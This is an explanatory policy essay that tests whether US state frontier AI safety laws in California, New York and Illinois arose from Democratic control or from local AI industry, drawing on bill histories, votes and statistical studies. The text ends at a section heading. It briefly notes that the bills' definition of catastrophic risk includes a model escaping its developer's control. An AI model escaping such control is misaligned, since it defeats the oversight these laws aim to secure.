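# Party or industry: why frontier AI safety bills began in California and New York

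## Frontier safety bills and the states where they have appeared

Frontier AI safety bills are US state bills that impose duties on developers of the most capable AI models to prevent catastrophic harm. California's legislature took up the first prominent one in 2024, and in 2025 California and New York became the first states to enact one. Democrats govern both states, and both are centres of the AI business. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in California, and New York has a large share of the investors and technology journalists who follow them. Either fact could explain why the laws began there. Another possible explanation is that advocates worried about AI catastrophes took their proposals to legislatures with enough staff to work on them. Illinois has since passed a law of the same kind, and Republicans have filed similar bills in states where no leading developer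 is based, so these explanations can now be checked against more than two states.

### What counts as a frontier safety bill

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most legislators use the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a measurable proxy for its capability. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, which comes from an executive order President Biden signed in 2023. Most of the newer bills add a revenue threshold of $500 million a year and reserve the heavier duties for the very few companies that meet both. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above the computation threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS. That is probably an undercount, since developers seldom publish how much computation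 they used and outsiders have to estimate it.

California, New York and Illinois define "catastrophic risk" in virtually the same way, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

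Covered developers must write and publish a safety plan that explains how they assess dangerous capabilities, what level of risk makes them act, and how they protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. They must also report serious incidents to a state authority, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and faster where lives are in immediate danger. Most of the bills protect employees who report dangers, but New York's law does not. Of the three enacted laws, only Illinois's requires a yearly outside audit.

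A full frontier safety bill targets catastrophic harm, uses a threshold to confine its duties to leading developers, and requires those developers to publish a safety plan. Most AI bills have none of these features. They deal with deepfakes, automated hiring, chatbots that talk to children, or prices that an algorithm sets from personal data, and they usually apply to whoever uses the system, however small the model. Frontier and foundation-model bills made up 2.9 per cent of the state AI bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025). MultiState, a firm that tracks thousands of state AI bills, reports a handful of catastrophic-risk bills each session in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

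Grouping frontier bills with other AI bills would show almost no party pattern, because AI law in general is not very partisan. Babwah Brennen (2026) found in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that by July 2026, 69 per cent of states under unified Democratic control (the governorship and both chambers of the legislature) had enacted some AI law that year, against 61 per cent of those under unified Republican control. Eight Republican states had enacted companion chatbot laws, compared with six Democratic ones. By contrast, Babwah Brennen writes in a heading that "blue states" are slowly advancing frontier laws.

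### From SB 1047 to SB 315

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, wrote SB 1047. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September 2024. Later bills were lighter, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described a turn from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

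New York legislators introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2025 and passed it that June. Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, in September 2025, so California had the first law even though New York's legislature had passed its bill first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE on December 19, 2025, on the condition that the legislature amend it to be nearly identical to SB 53. Illinois legislators sent SB 315 to Governor JB Pritzker on June 26, 2026, and a tracker from the law firm Steptoe (2026), updated on August 3, lists it as enacted. In October, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, still listed only those three states as having such laws.

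### The states

The table lists the main bill or bills in each state from 2024 to 2026. Party control is for the 2026 sessions. Several states had competing versions (Illinois had at least four besides SB 315), and the table lists the one that went furthest.

| State | Bill | Sponsor's party | Control of state government | Frontier lab headquarters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 (2024) | Democratic | Democratic | Yes | Vetoed, September 2024 |
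| California | SB 53 (2025) | Democratic | Democratic | Yes | Signed, September 2025 |
| New York | RAISE Act (2025) | Democratic | Democratic | No | Signed, December 2025 |
| Illinois | SB 315 (2026) | Democratic | Democratic | No | Law by August 2026 |
| Massachusetts | S 2630 | Democratic | Democratic | No | Not enacted |
| Michigan | HB 4668 (2025) | Republican | Divided | No | Cleared a committee, September 2025; not enacted |
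| Nebraska | LB 1083 (2026) | Republican | Republican | No | Postponed indefinitely, April 2026 |
| Tennessee | HB 1898 / SB 2171 (2026) | Republican | Republican | No | Passed House, died in Senate |
| Utah | HB 286 (2026) | Republican | Republican | No | Not enacted |
| Connecticut (partial) | SB 5, section 2 (2026) | Democratic | Democratic | No | Signed, May 2026 |
| Minnesota (partial) | HF 4532 / SF 4509 (2026) | Democratic | Divided | No | Sent to committee, March 2026 |
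| Vermont (partial) | H.341 | Democratic | Divided | No | Not enacted |

Nebraska's legislature has a single chamber and is officially nonpartisan, but Senator Tanya Storer is a Republican, as are the governor and most legislators.

Eight states have had a full frontier safety bill. The "partial" rows are judgement calls, and drawing the line elsewhere would change the count slightly. Connecticut's law uses the familiar definition of catastrophic risk and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the same computing and revenue thresholds as California and New York. But it only gives employees whistleblower protection and requires large developers to set up internal channels for reporting risk. It does not require developers to publish a plan or report incidents to the state. The Senate version of Minnesota's bill carries the RAISE name and has a full set of duties, including a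 safety protocol and incident reports within 72 hours. However, the bill text at the Minnesota Legislature defines a developer as anyone who "has trained at least one artificial intelligence model", which would include a graduate student who had trained one. Vermont's H.341 mixes rules for foundation models with rules for automated decisions, which other states handle in separate bills, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*.

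Virginia does not belong on the list of states with frontier safety bills. IAPP's *US State AI Governance Legislation Tracker 2026* (2026), from an association of privacy professionals, marks Virginia's HB 713 with the same letter as the frontier bills because that letter covers any provision aimed at foundation or general-purpose models. The bill would have required a set of disclosures in a model's terms of service, according to the summary in VPAP's *HB713* (2026), and did not address catastrophe.

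Two more states might belong on the list. LegiScan's *NJ A5275* (2026) lists a June 2026 New Jersey bill that "requires certain artificial intelligence developers to make certain disclosures to Attorney General", but the title does not specify whether these are frontier developers. A MultiState map caption includes New Jersey among the states that have already passed a safety law, but the accompanying article does not, nor does any other source. In Louisiana, draft text from the state legislature repeats California's exclusions for frontier models nearly word for word. If the draft also imposes the usual duties, Louisiana would be the fourth state under unified Republican control on the list, though with a bill rather than a law.

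### Where the labs are

A frontier lab is a company that develops frontier models, and a lab state is one where such a company has its headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic have theirs in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park, all in California. Microsoft, in Redmond, and Amazon, in Seattle, make Washington the second lab state. Washington is the state most like California, with unified Democratic control, giant technology companies and a large AI workforce, but arguments about California and New York tend to leave it out. IAPP's list from March 2026 has five entries for Washington, none of them marked as covering foundation or frontier models.

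xAI is the awkward one. Elon Musk's AI company grew up in Palo Alto, California, and put its best-known data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In February 2026 SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought it, and SpaceX has its headquarters in Starbase, Texas. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London and counts as Californian only because of its parent company, so consistency makes xAI Texan. Someone who would rather go by xAI's own offices would put it back in California, and then no Republican-governed state has a lab at all.

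New York is not a lab state by this measure. It has IBM, which trains models well short of the frontier, and large offices of companies based elsewhere. Offices are a poor basis for sorting states because the large labs have them in many places. Data centres are worse, since counting them would make Tennessee a lab state because of one site in Memphis. Counting investment or media instead would make New York a lab state, and then the first two laws would both come from Democratic states with an AI industry.

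### Four kinds of state

During the 2026 sessions, Democrats had unified control of 16 states and Republicans of 23, while 11 were divided. The table sorts the unified states into four cells by party and by whether a lab is present. In its simplest form, the party explanation is that Democratic control makes these bills more likely whether or not a state has a lab. The industry explanation is that a lab's presence makes them more likely under either party. The last two columns count states and exclude partial bills.

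| Control, lab presence | Number of states | Party explanation predicts | Industry explanation predicts | States with a full bill | States with a law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic, lab | 2 (California, Washington) | Bills and laws | Bills and laws | 1 | 1 |
| Democratic, no lab | 14 | Bills and laws | Few or none | 3 | 2 |
| Republican, lab | 1 (Texas) | Few or none | Bills and laws | 0 | 0 |
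| Republican, no lab | 22 | Few or none | Few or none | 3 | 0 |
| Divided, no lab | 11 | Somewhere between | Few or none | 1 | 0 |

California fits both the party and the industry explanation, so it doesn't favor either. The two explanations make different predictions about Democratic states without a lab and Republican states with one. Two of the 14 Democratic states without a lab have frontier safety laws, which counts against the industry explanation in its simple form. This is only weak support for the party explanation, however, because the other twelve have no such law, and eleven of those have had no full bill either.

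Texas is the only Republican-governed state with a frontier lab, and even that depends on not counting xAI as Californian. Texas has no frontier safety bill in the table, as the party explanation predicts, but it differs from California in other ways too. For example, its legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so it had just one in this period. There are few cases to compare because frontier labs grew up near older technology companies and their researchers, in the San Francisco Bay Area and Seattle, and both California and Washington vote Democratic. With at most one Republican case, we can't estimate how having a home lab affects legislation under Republican government.

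The evidence from Democratic states is also thin. If chance alone had distributed three laws among the 39 states with unified party control, all three would have been in Democratic states about 6 per cent of the time (560 of 9,139 possible combinations). That is suggestive, but it overstates the evidence because the calculation treats the laws as independent. New York rewrote its law to match California's, and Illinois legislators built on both. If one Democratic state acted and two others copied it, the question becomes why those two copied it and Massachusetts, so far, has not.

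The party and industry explanations could also both be wrong, or both be partly right. The cells don't record whether a state has active advocates, legislators who made the subject their own, or a large legislative staff, and a state in any cell could have any of these. Lobbying also complicates the industry explanation. A lab in the state may give legislators expertise and a reason to care, but it may equally give them a powerful constituent who opposes the bill, which would reverse the prediction for the lab cells.

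### Filing a bill and passing one

In the table, party appears to matter much more if one counts laws rather than bills. Of the eight states with a full bill, Democrats were the lead sponsors in four and Republicans in the other four. The gap by party control is modest, with bills in 4 of 16 Democratic states (25 per cent) and 3 of 23 Republican ones (13 per cent). Democratic states have enacted three laws, and Republican states have enacted none.

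The introduction of a bill and its passage into law need separate explanations because different people are responsible for them. A single legislator can file a bill, perhaps with text borrowed from another state and help from an advocacy group. To become law, the bill needs majorities in both chambers (Nebraska has only one), leaders willing to schedule the votes, and normally a governor's signature. Opponents can try to block it at every stage. Lobbying by companies and pressure from Washington, D.C. have little effect until a bill starts to advance.

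Tennessee is the clearest case. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) records a 94–0 vote in the state's House on April 16, 2026, for a bill whose sponsors were almost all Republicans. The Senate had sent its own version back to committee the day before, and the bill never became law. It did not fail for lack of Republicans willing to vote for a frontier safety bill. The wording of such bills does not seem to explain why they fail in Republican states either. Nebraska's bill used the same thresholds of more than fifty people killed or seriously injured and $500 million in revenue, according to Nebraska Legislature's *AI safety regulations considered*. Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah all added child-safety duties to the catastrophic-risk ones, but so did one of the competing bills in Illinois, as Pluribus News reported in *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*.

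Researchers at Brookings compared how many AI bills of every kind states introduced and found high activity in two overlapping groups: Democratic-leaning states with younger populations, and high-income states with Democratic governors. California, New York and Illinois belong to both groups, but so do Maryland, New Jersey and Washington, none of which has passed a frontier safety law. The study is therefore a much better guide to which legislatures are active on AI than to which will pass frontier safety laws.

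Unified Democratic control has not guaranteed that a frontier safety bill becomes law. Newsom issued his veto while Democrats held California's governorship and both legislative chambers. Massachusetts also has a Democratic governor and legislature, but its bill is still not law, even though it reproduces California's text and uses thresholds that other states have already accepted.

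## The view that Democratic politics explains the pattern

Democratic control could be close to necessary for a frontier safety law, even though it does not guarantee one. This is the more serious version of the party explanation. Democrats are more willing than Republicans to regulate business, and frontier safety laws regulate some of the largest businesses in the country. On this view, legislators may file such bills in any state, but the bills become law only under unified Democratic control.

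### The case for party

All three enacted laws fit this view, and a survey gives direct evidence that the parties differ on regulating AI. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Of the Democrats who replied, 67 per cent preferred formal government regulation of AI to softer kinds of oversight. Only 38 per cent of Republicans did, while 53 per cent preferred the softer kinds and 8 per cent wanted industry to regulate itself. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher among the groups whose views they considered worth hearing. But only 129 offices replied, a little under 2 per cent. About 43 of those were Democratic, so the 67 per cent comes to roughly 29 people, none of them from California. The 29-point gap is too big to be chance even in groups this small, but those who replied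 may not resemble the 98 per cent who didn't.

A survey of local officials in 2022 and 2023 also supports this view. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports regressions in which party was the only personal characteristic with a statistically significant link to support for rules on deploying AI. The coefficient of −0.298 presumably means that Republicans were less supportive, since the coefficient for stronger antitrust policy is also negative.

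Party may also matter through national politics, apart from any general taste for regulation. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to Brookings, directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws and threatens to withhold federal infrastructure money from states that keep them. A Republican governor who signs a frontier bill now defies a president of the same party, while a Democratic governor may even gain from the fight. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, expected federal pressure to slow some Republican states. They also suggest that the administration's push for a moratorium on state AI regulation "kick-started" several efforts in Democratic states, including New York's RAISE Act. But RAISE was filed about two months before House Republicans put the moratorium into their budget bill, so the moratorium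 can't have prompted the filing, though it may well have helped the bill pass.

The votes on the laws themselves are harder to explain by ideology alone. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Democrats hold only 40 of its 59 seats, so at least 12 Republicans voted for the bill. California looks more partisan. Its Senate passed an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*. But after Senator Scott Wiener added the duty to publish safety plans, the final Senate vote was 29 to 8, in a chamber with 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans. That is about what a party-line vote would produce, although a press release from Wiener's office, *What They Are Saying*, called the bill's passage bipartisan.

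Illinois Republicans could not have blocked SB 315, and a legislator who expects to lose risks little by voting yes. If party matters, it probably matters most when the majority's leaders decide which bills reach the floor, and roll calls don't record those decisions.

### Which AI bills became law from 2018 to 2022

Three laws are too few for a statistical model, so the best available check comes from studies of state AI bills in general. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) uses a National Conference of State Legislatures database of 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law.

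Their main model has one row of data for each state in each year. The outcome is 0 in a year when the state still has no AI law and 1 in the year when it passes its first, after which the state leaves the data. They then fit a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × (unified Democratic government) + b₂ × (Trump's vote share) + b₃ × (share of the US economy) + …

Here p is the probability that a state adopts its first AI law that year, and the dots stand for twelve other variables, including unemployment, inflation, education and the average ideology of the legislature. A one-unit increase in a variable with coefficient b multiplies the odds of adoption by e to the power b.

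Parinandi and colleagues also fit a version in which a state can adopt several laws, and another in which the outcome is whether a bill was introduced. Their supplement adds an "ordered" model, which scores how far a bill got: 0 for no bill, 1 for introduction, 2 for passage in one chamber, 3 for passage in both and 4 for the governor's approval. The table gives the coefficients that bear on party and industry, with standard errors in brackets. One star marks significance at the 10 per cent level, two at 5 per cent and three at 1 per cent.

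| Outcome | Observations | Unified Democratic government | Trump's vote share | Share of US economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI law | 266 | 2.19* (1.23) | −0.08 (0.12) | 0.30* (0.16) |
| Any AI law | 305 | 1.79* (0.94) | −0.09 (0.08) | 0.21* (0.09) |
| Bill introduced | 417 | 0.02 (0.79) | −0.12** (0.05) | 0.01 (0.12) |
| How far a bill got | 413 | 0.834* (0.439) | −0.125** (0.054) | 0.322*** (0.097) |

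The coefficient of 2.19 is large, meaning that unified Democratic control multiplies the odds of a first AI law by about nine. But the estimate is very imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from slightly lower odds to odds about a hundred times higher, and the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level, while social scientists usually want 5 per cent. Parinandi and colleagues see "some support" for the idea that unified Democratic government predicts adoption, but Jacobson and colleagues cite the same article as evidence that unified party government "does not appear to explain adoption."

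The estimate is imprecise partly because the model includes four partisan measures at once: unified Democratic control, the governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and Trump's share of the vote. These move together, since states that vote against Trump tend to elect Democratic governors and liberal legislatures. The coefficient on unified control therefore measures only what control adds with the other three held constant, and there is little variation left to estimate it from. A joint test of all four would test the party explanation more fairly, but the article doesn't report one.

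The coefficient on unified control falls from 2.19 for the passage of bills to 0.02 for their introduction, while Trump's vote share becomes significant. Ten extra points for Trump cut the odds of an introduction by about 70 per cent. Frontier bills show a similar contrast, with a modest party gap in filing and a complete one in enactment. These results suggest but don't quite establish that party control matters for passing AI bills and not for filing them. Both coefficients have wide margins of error and, treated as independent estimates, they differ by about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance.

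The ordered model doesn't settle the question either. If it is a logistic model like the others, a bill's odds of getting further are 2.3 times as high under unified control. But such models normally assume that a factor has the same effect at every step from introduction to signature, which is the point in doubt.

Economic size predicts adoption at least as well as party does. It is positive in both adoption models and strongest in the ordered one. (The article's table marks the 0.21 coefficient as significant only at 10 per cent, although it is more than twice its standard error and would normally be significant at 5 per cent.) Parinandi and colleagues intend this variable partly to reflect AI, noting that large states like California and Texas have been centres of AI innovation. But it is a poor measure of the AI industry. Florida has one of the largest state economies and no frontier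 lab, while Washington State has two frontier labs and a much smaller economy.

A bigger problem with applying the model to frontier bills is that it mostly isn't about regulation. Jacobson and colleagues counted 19 AI measures enacted from 2019 to 2022 and found that only six set up new regulatory regimes. The others mostly promoted the technology, studied it or built up state expertise. Mississippi's measure, for example, was a computer science curriculum that includes AI. Because the model treats that measure and a law restraining AI companies as the same outcome, it provides little evidence about which party restrains those companies.

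Newer data has the same weakness. *Regulate, Promote, or Study?* (Langehennig and Roney, 2026) classified 3,124 state AI bills and found that 61.7 per cent were regulatory and about a quarter only set up task forces, studies and reports. Raw counts can even reverse the party pattern. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), an analysis for the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, looked at 1,065 AI bills active in 2025. States that Trump won had 42 per cent of the bills but 62 per cent of the 219 that became law, so about 30 per cent of AI bills passed in those states, against 13 per cent elsewhere.

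That comparison makes Republican states look somewhat better than they should, because the data ends on August 11, seven weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. Still, a general reluctance among Republicans to legislate on AI can't explain why none of their states has a frontier law. If party is the reason, the partisan difference must be specific to this kind of bill.

### How legislators voted

Parinandi and colleagues provide more relevant evidence because they studied the votes of individual legislators and distinguished between consumer protection bills and bills that promote the industry. They describe their data as over 1,700 votes on 32 roll calls, though the models that pool both kinds of bill use 3,003. They counted a bill as consumer protection if it mentioned safeguarding the public from misuse of AI, preventing discrimination or promoting equal opportunity. Their data included no frontier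 safety bills, but such a bill would probably have qualified.

On these bills, being a Republican lowered the predicted chance of a yes vote from 99.8 per cent to 84 per cent, even after controlling for ideology. This is the best statistical support for the premise that Democrats are more willing to regulate AI, but a typical Republican was still predicted to vote yes. There was no clear party difference on the other AI bills.

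That figure is hard to apply to Republican states because 17 of the 18 consumer-protection bills in the voting data came from states under unified Democratic control. The exception was Idaho's. Nearly all the Republicans in the sample were therefore in the minority, voting on bills that Democratic leaders had chosen to bring forward, and minority parties oppose majorities for many reasons. Tennessee's 94–0 House vote suggests that Republicans can vote quite differently on their own AI bills in chambers they control.

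Parinandi and colleagues found that party unity grew faster on AI roll calls than on other issues, and that by the last year of the period the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote. They do not claim a cause. Their printed formula for party unity would give a score of zero to both a perfect party-line vote and a unanimous one. This is probably a misprint, but if they calculated unity that way, the trend means something else.

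In the Niskanen Center's podcast interview *Making AI policy* (2025), Parinandi called the study "already dated" because its data ends in 2022. Democratic and Republican states had since competed to attract AI companies and data centres, and Parinandi saw "a lot more hesitancy among Democrats" about restricting the industry. Asked about fears of human extinction, Parinandi said that legislators were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem." This may be the clearest reason for caution in applying the study to frontier safety bills, which exist because some people think AI is not a normal policy problem. How the parties vote on facial recognition may not predict how they vote on these bills.

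### Younger, richer and Democratic

The more recent Brookings comparison of how many AI bills states introduce, published in January 2026, covers 385 bills up to October 2025. It used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome, rather than regression, which estimates the separate effect of each factor while holding the others fixed.

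In the usual version, researchers first give each state a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs to a group such as "high-income states". For a combination, the lowest score counts. A state that scores 0.9 on leaning Democratic and 0.3 on having a young population scores 0.3 on being both. Researchers then look for combinations whose members reliably show the outcome, and measure how much of the outcome each one accounts for:

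coverage = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ yᵢ

Here xᵢ is state i's score on the combination and yᵢ is its score on the outcome, in this case introducing many AI bills. A coverage of 1 would mean that the combination accounted for all the high bill activity.

Brookings compared states on five conditions: the age of the population, income per head, success in reducing poverty, the governor's party and the party lean of the electorate. Combinations of these conditions defined the two active groups, young Democratic-leaning states and rich states with Democratic governors. The first group had coverage between 0.50 and 0.75. A Republican-leaning electorate was enough by itself for low activity.

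A state can belong to the first group without a Democratic governor, as Nevada did under a Republican one. This agrees with Parinandi and colleagues' model of bill introductions, in which Trump's vote share mattered and unified Democratic control did not. Two quite different methods therefore suggest that the number of AI bills a state's legislators file has more to do with how its voters lean than with which party controls its government, though neither shows that party is irrelevant.

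However, the method finds patterns easily, because five conditions that can each be present, absent or ignored give 242 possible combinations for only 50 states. For bills protecting individuals, the combination it identified was a Democratic-leaning electorate, high income and high poverty, and Brookings names California and New York as the model cases. These are the two states whose frontier laws need explaining, but it would be odd to conclude that inequality produces AI safety law. The classification of individual states is also unreliable. Brookings puts Virginia among states with a Republican governor when it discusses transparency bills and among those with a Democratic governor when it discusses governance bills.

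None of the five conditions measures the AI industry. If the presence of AI companies made California active, the analysis could not show this, and the effect would appear to come from income, youth or Democratic voters.

Two months later the same team came closer to measuring industry. In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) added an index of "human capital", which includes patents, science and engineering degrees and the share of high-tech jobs, and an index of the business environment, which includes access to capital and entrepreneurship. They looked for the conditions under which bills did not pass. The strongest was a weak business environment, followed by low human capital and then by the combination of high income and Democratic-leaning voters. That combination is a problem for the party explanation because it describes California,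 New York and Illinois fairly well. Denford and colleagues speculate that powerful technology companies in such states persuade legislators to slow bills down.

The study offers no evidence about lobbying, and its outcome measure is coarse. "Not passed" includes both bills that had failed and bills that were still alive on October 20, 2025. New York's RAISE Act was still alive because both chambers had approved it but Hochul had not yet signed it. The human-capital index also isn't specific to frontier AI, so a state with many biotechnology firms and universities would score well on it. The study does show that the apparent effect of party depends on which outcome is measured and what else is in the analysis. The same team first found that Democratic-leaning states introduced the most AI bills, and later that some of those states had trouble passing them.

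### How early agreement broke down

If the parties once agreed about AI and later split, party is not a fixed cause, and the reason for the split matters. In a survey by Jacobson and colleagues in 2021 and 2022, almost two thirds of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. On the question closest to a frontier safety bill, 45 per cent supported requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products. Again the parties did not differ significantly, though the sample was so small that the survey could have missed a moderate gap.

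Jacobson and colleagues followed four sets of bills through committees and floor debates in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado to see what turned agreement into conflict. They looked at how legislators defined the problem, what kind of rule they proposed, who testified and which existing policy area each bill fell into.

In Idaho in 2019, a Republican legislator proposed rules for the algorithms that help decide whether a defendant stays in jail before trial. The bill originally required developers to show that the tools were free of bias. After other legislators disputed that racial bias existed, the sponsor dropped that requirement and argued for transparency alone, and the bill passed unanimously. One of its main backers was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, who lose business when courts release people without bail. Republican legislators listen to industry, but industry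 sometimes wants regulation, particularly of a competitor.

In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against an amendment requiring some employers to report the race of applicants and hires. In Colorado, a 2021 bill against discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, after insurers opposed it and civil rights and consumer groups supported it. A 2022 bill on facial recognition won some Republican support. All six academics who gave evidence backed it, and it covered schools as well as the police, so legislators didn't debate it only as a crime issue.

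Jacobson and colleagues conclude that agreement depended on the problem being new and the rules being light. It weakened as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had positions, as developers learned to lobby, and as legislators moved from disclosure to stronger rules. They call some of the early agreement a "pseudo-consensus" because Democrats may have seen a notification rule as a step toward further regulation, while Republicans may have seen it as a way to avoid further regulation.

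Four cases can't establish how common any of this was, and Jacobson and colleagues deliberately chose bills that became law, so they could not observe party conflict killing a bill. Still, their account reasonably suggests that frontier bills would attract support from both parties, because catastrophic risk is a new problem not clearly identified with either party and the bills' main duties are publication and reporting. The Illinois Senate vote fits this, as does Republican sponsorship of some of the bills. The California Senate's vote on SB 53 went from 37–0 to 29–8 as the bill acquired heavier duties, which fits the account of hardening rules. But the Illinois bill had the toughest duty of the three laws, a yearly outside audit, and passed by the widest margin of the final votes, so the strength of the rules evidently doesn't fully explain the votes.

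If this account is right, the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws matters more than any older difference between the parties over regulation, because it gives Republicans a party position on a subject where many of them had none. The party effect on frontier bills might then be larger than the older studies suggest, and more recent. But the campaign could not explain why California took up SB 1047 in 2024, because Biden was still president and it had not begun.

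### Party and the missing measure of industry

None of these studies includes a direct measure of a state's AI industry, so the apparent effect of party in any of them could be an effect of industry. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, which arises when a missing factor affects the outcome and is more common in one of the groups being compared.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 20 Democratic and 20 Republican states, and party has no effect on whether a state produces a frontier bill. Suppose also that having an AI industry raises the chance of a bill from 10 per cent to 60 per cent, and that eight of the Democratic states and two of the Republican ones have such an industry.

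| Invented states | Number | Chance of a bill | Expected bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic, AI industry | 8 | 60% | 4.8 |
| Democratic, no AI industry | 12 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Republican, AI industry | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Republican, no AI industry | 18 | 10% | 1.8 |

Democratic states can expect 6 bills among 20 and Republican states 3 among 20. A researcher who recorded only party would find rates of 30 and 15 per cent, and might report that Democratic control doubles the chance of a bill. The general rule is:

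apparent party gap = true party effect + (industry effect × difference in the share of states with an industry)

With these numbers, that is 0 + 50 × (0.40 − 0.10), or 15 percentage points.

Leaving out industry can also make the effect of party look too small. Suppose that, in the same 40 states, Democratic control raises the chance of a bill by 20 points, while a home industry lowers it by 30 because the companies fight regulation. The apparent party gap is then 20 − 30 × 0.30, or 11 points, and the researcher understates the effect of party by almost half. So party findings that leave out industry may be too high or too low, depending on whether a home industry helps or hurts these bills.

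The location of frontier lab headquarters can't account for the whole party gap in enacted laws. Labs have their headquarters in 2 of the 16 states under unified Democratic control and 1 of the 23 under unified Republican control, a difference of about 8 percentage points. Even if every state with a lab enacted a law and no other state did, the party gap would be only about 8 points. The actual gap is 19 points (3 of 16 states against none). Lab location could account for most of the gap in bills filed, which is 12 points.

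If the industry is defined to include investors, researchers and technology media, it might differ more between Democratic and Republican states, leaving less of the pattern for party to explain. Legislative staffing could also account for some of the pattern attributed to party. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, found that Democrats controlled six of the ten best-resourced legislatures.

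Excluding the lab states leaves 14 Democratic and 22 Republican states, and the two with frontier laws, New York and Illinois, are both Democratic. Chance alone would produce that result about 14 per cent of the time (91 of 630 possible pairs), compared with 6 per cent when California is included. If New York's investors and media count as an AI industry, New York must also be excluded, which leaves Illinois as the only state with a frontier law to support the party explanation.

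## The view that the location of the AI industry explains the pattern

California has most of the leading labs and passed the first law, so the labs' presence may have led to the law. For that to happen, it must have changed what some legislator knew or wanted. Legislators may learn about the dangers from engineers in their districts. They may feel responsible for the companies their state hosts, or think the state has more power over those companies than over others. Or local investors and journalists may keep attention on AI until somebody files a bill. There is fairly good evidence that California's main sponsor learned about the dangers from local engineers, but the evidence for the other explanations is weaker.

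### Learning from engineers nearby

If this explanation is right, we should expect that the sponsor met such people before writing the bill and learned something from them that a legislator in another state couldn't easily have read.

Wiener's account meets the first condition. Two law researchers interviewed the senator, who represents San Francisco, on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). Wiener said that people who worked at AI labs or had founded startups asked to talk about AI safety. At a series of dinners and salons, they described the promise of what they were building and their worry that government was relying on the labs' non-binding pledges. He said the first version of SB 1047 "was the result of those conversations." He published an outline of the bill in 2023, about six months before the full text.

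*SB 1047 our side of the story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a supporter of the bill, quotes a New York Times report that the salons also drew activists and amateur philosophers, and credits much of the bill's detail to the three advocacy groups that co-sponsored it. San Francisco has many AI engineers and many people who work on AI's risks, and some people do both, so attending a salon could count as learning from industry or as being lobbied by advocates.

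The local industry gave Wiener a supply of informed people, but those who came to him were not speaking for their employers, and some disagreed with their own companies. An interviewer on an earlier Lawfare podcast told Wiener that much of the tech world opposed SB 1047, including some of his constituents in San Francisco. Wiener later said that polls found more support for the bill among tech workers than among the general public, though Frazier doubted that polls about AI mean much.

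Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, learned about AI differently. He has a master's degree in computer science and worked for four years at the data analytics company Palantir, according to City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* (2025). He represents part of Manhattan, where candidates with that kind of career are presumably more common than in most districts, so New York's technology sector may have helped indirectly. But in explaining why they introduced the act, its two sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), cited a public warning about bioweapons from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and similar warnings from scientists and international bodies, all of which legislators in other states could also read.

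So local learning explains who went first better than it explains who followed. In early 2023 few state legislators anywhere were thinking about catastrophic AI risk, and a dinner invitation from lab employees may have mattered a great deal. By 2025 newspapers were covering the arguments widely, and a legislator who wanted a bill could start from California's. Wiener also mentioned working with legislators from New York and a few other states, which is another way knowledge could have spread beyond San Francisco.

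### Responsibility for the companies at home

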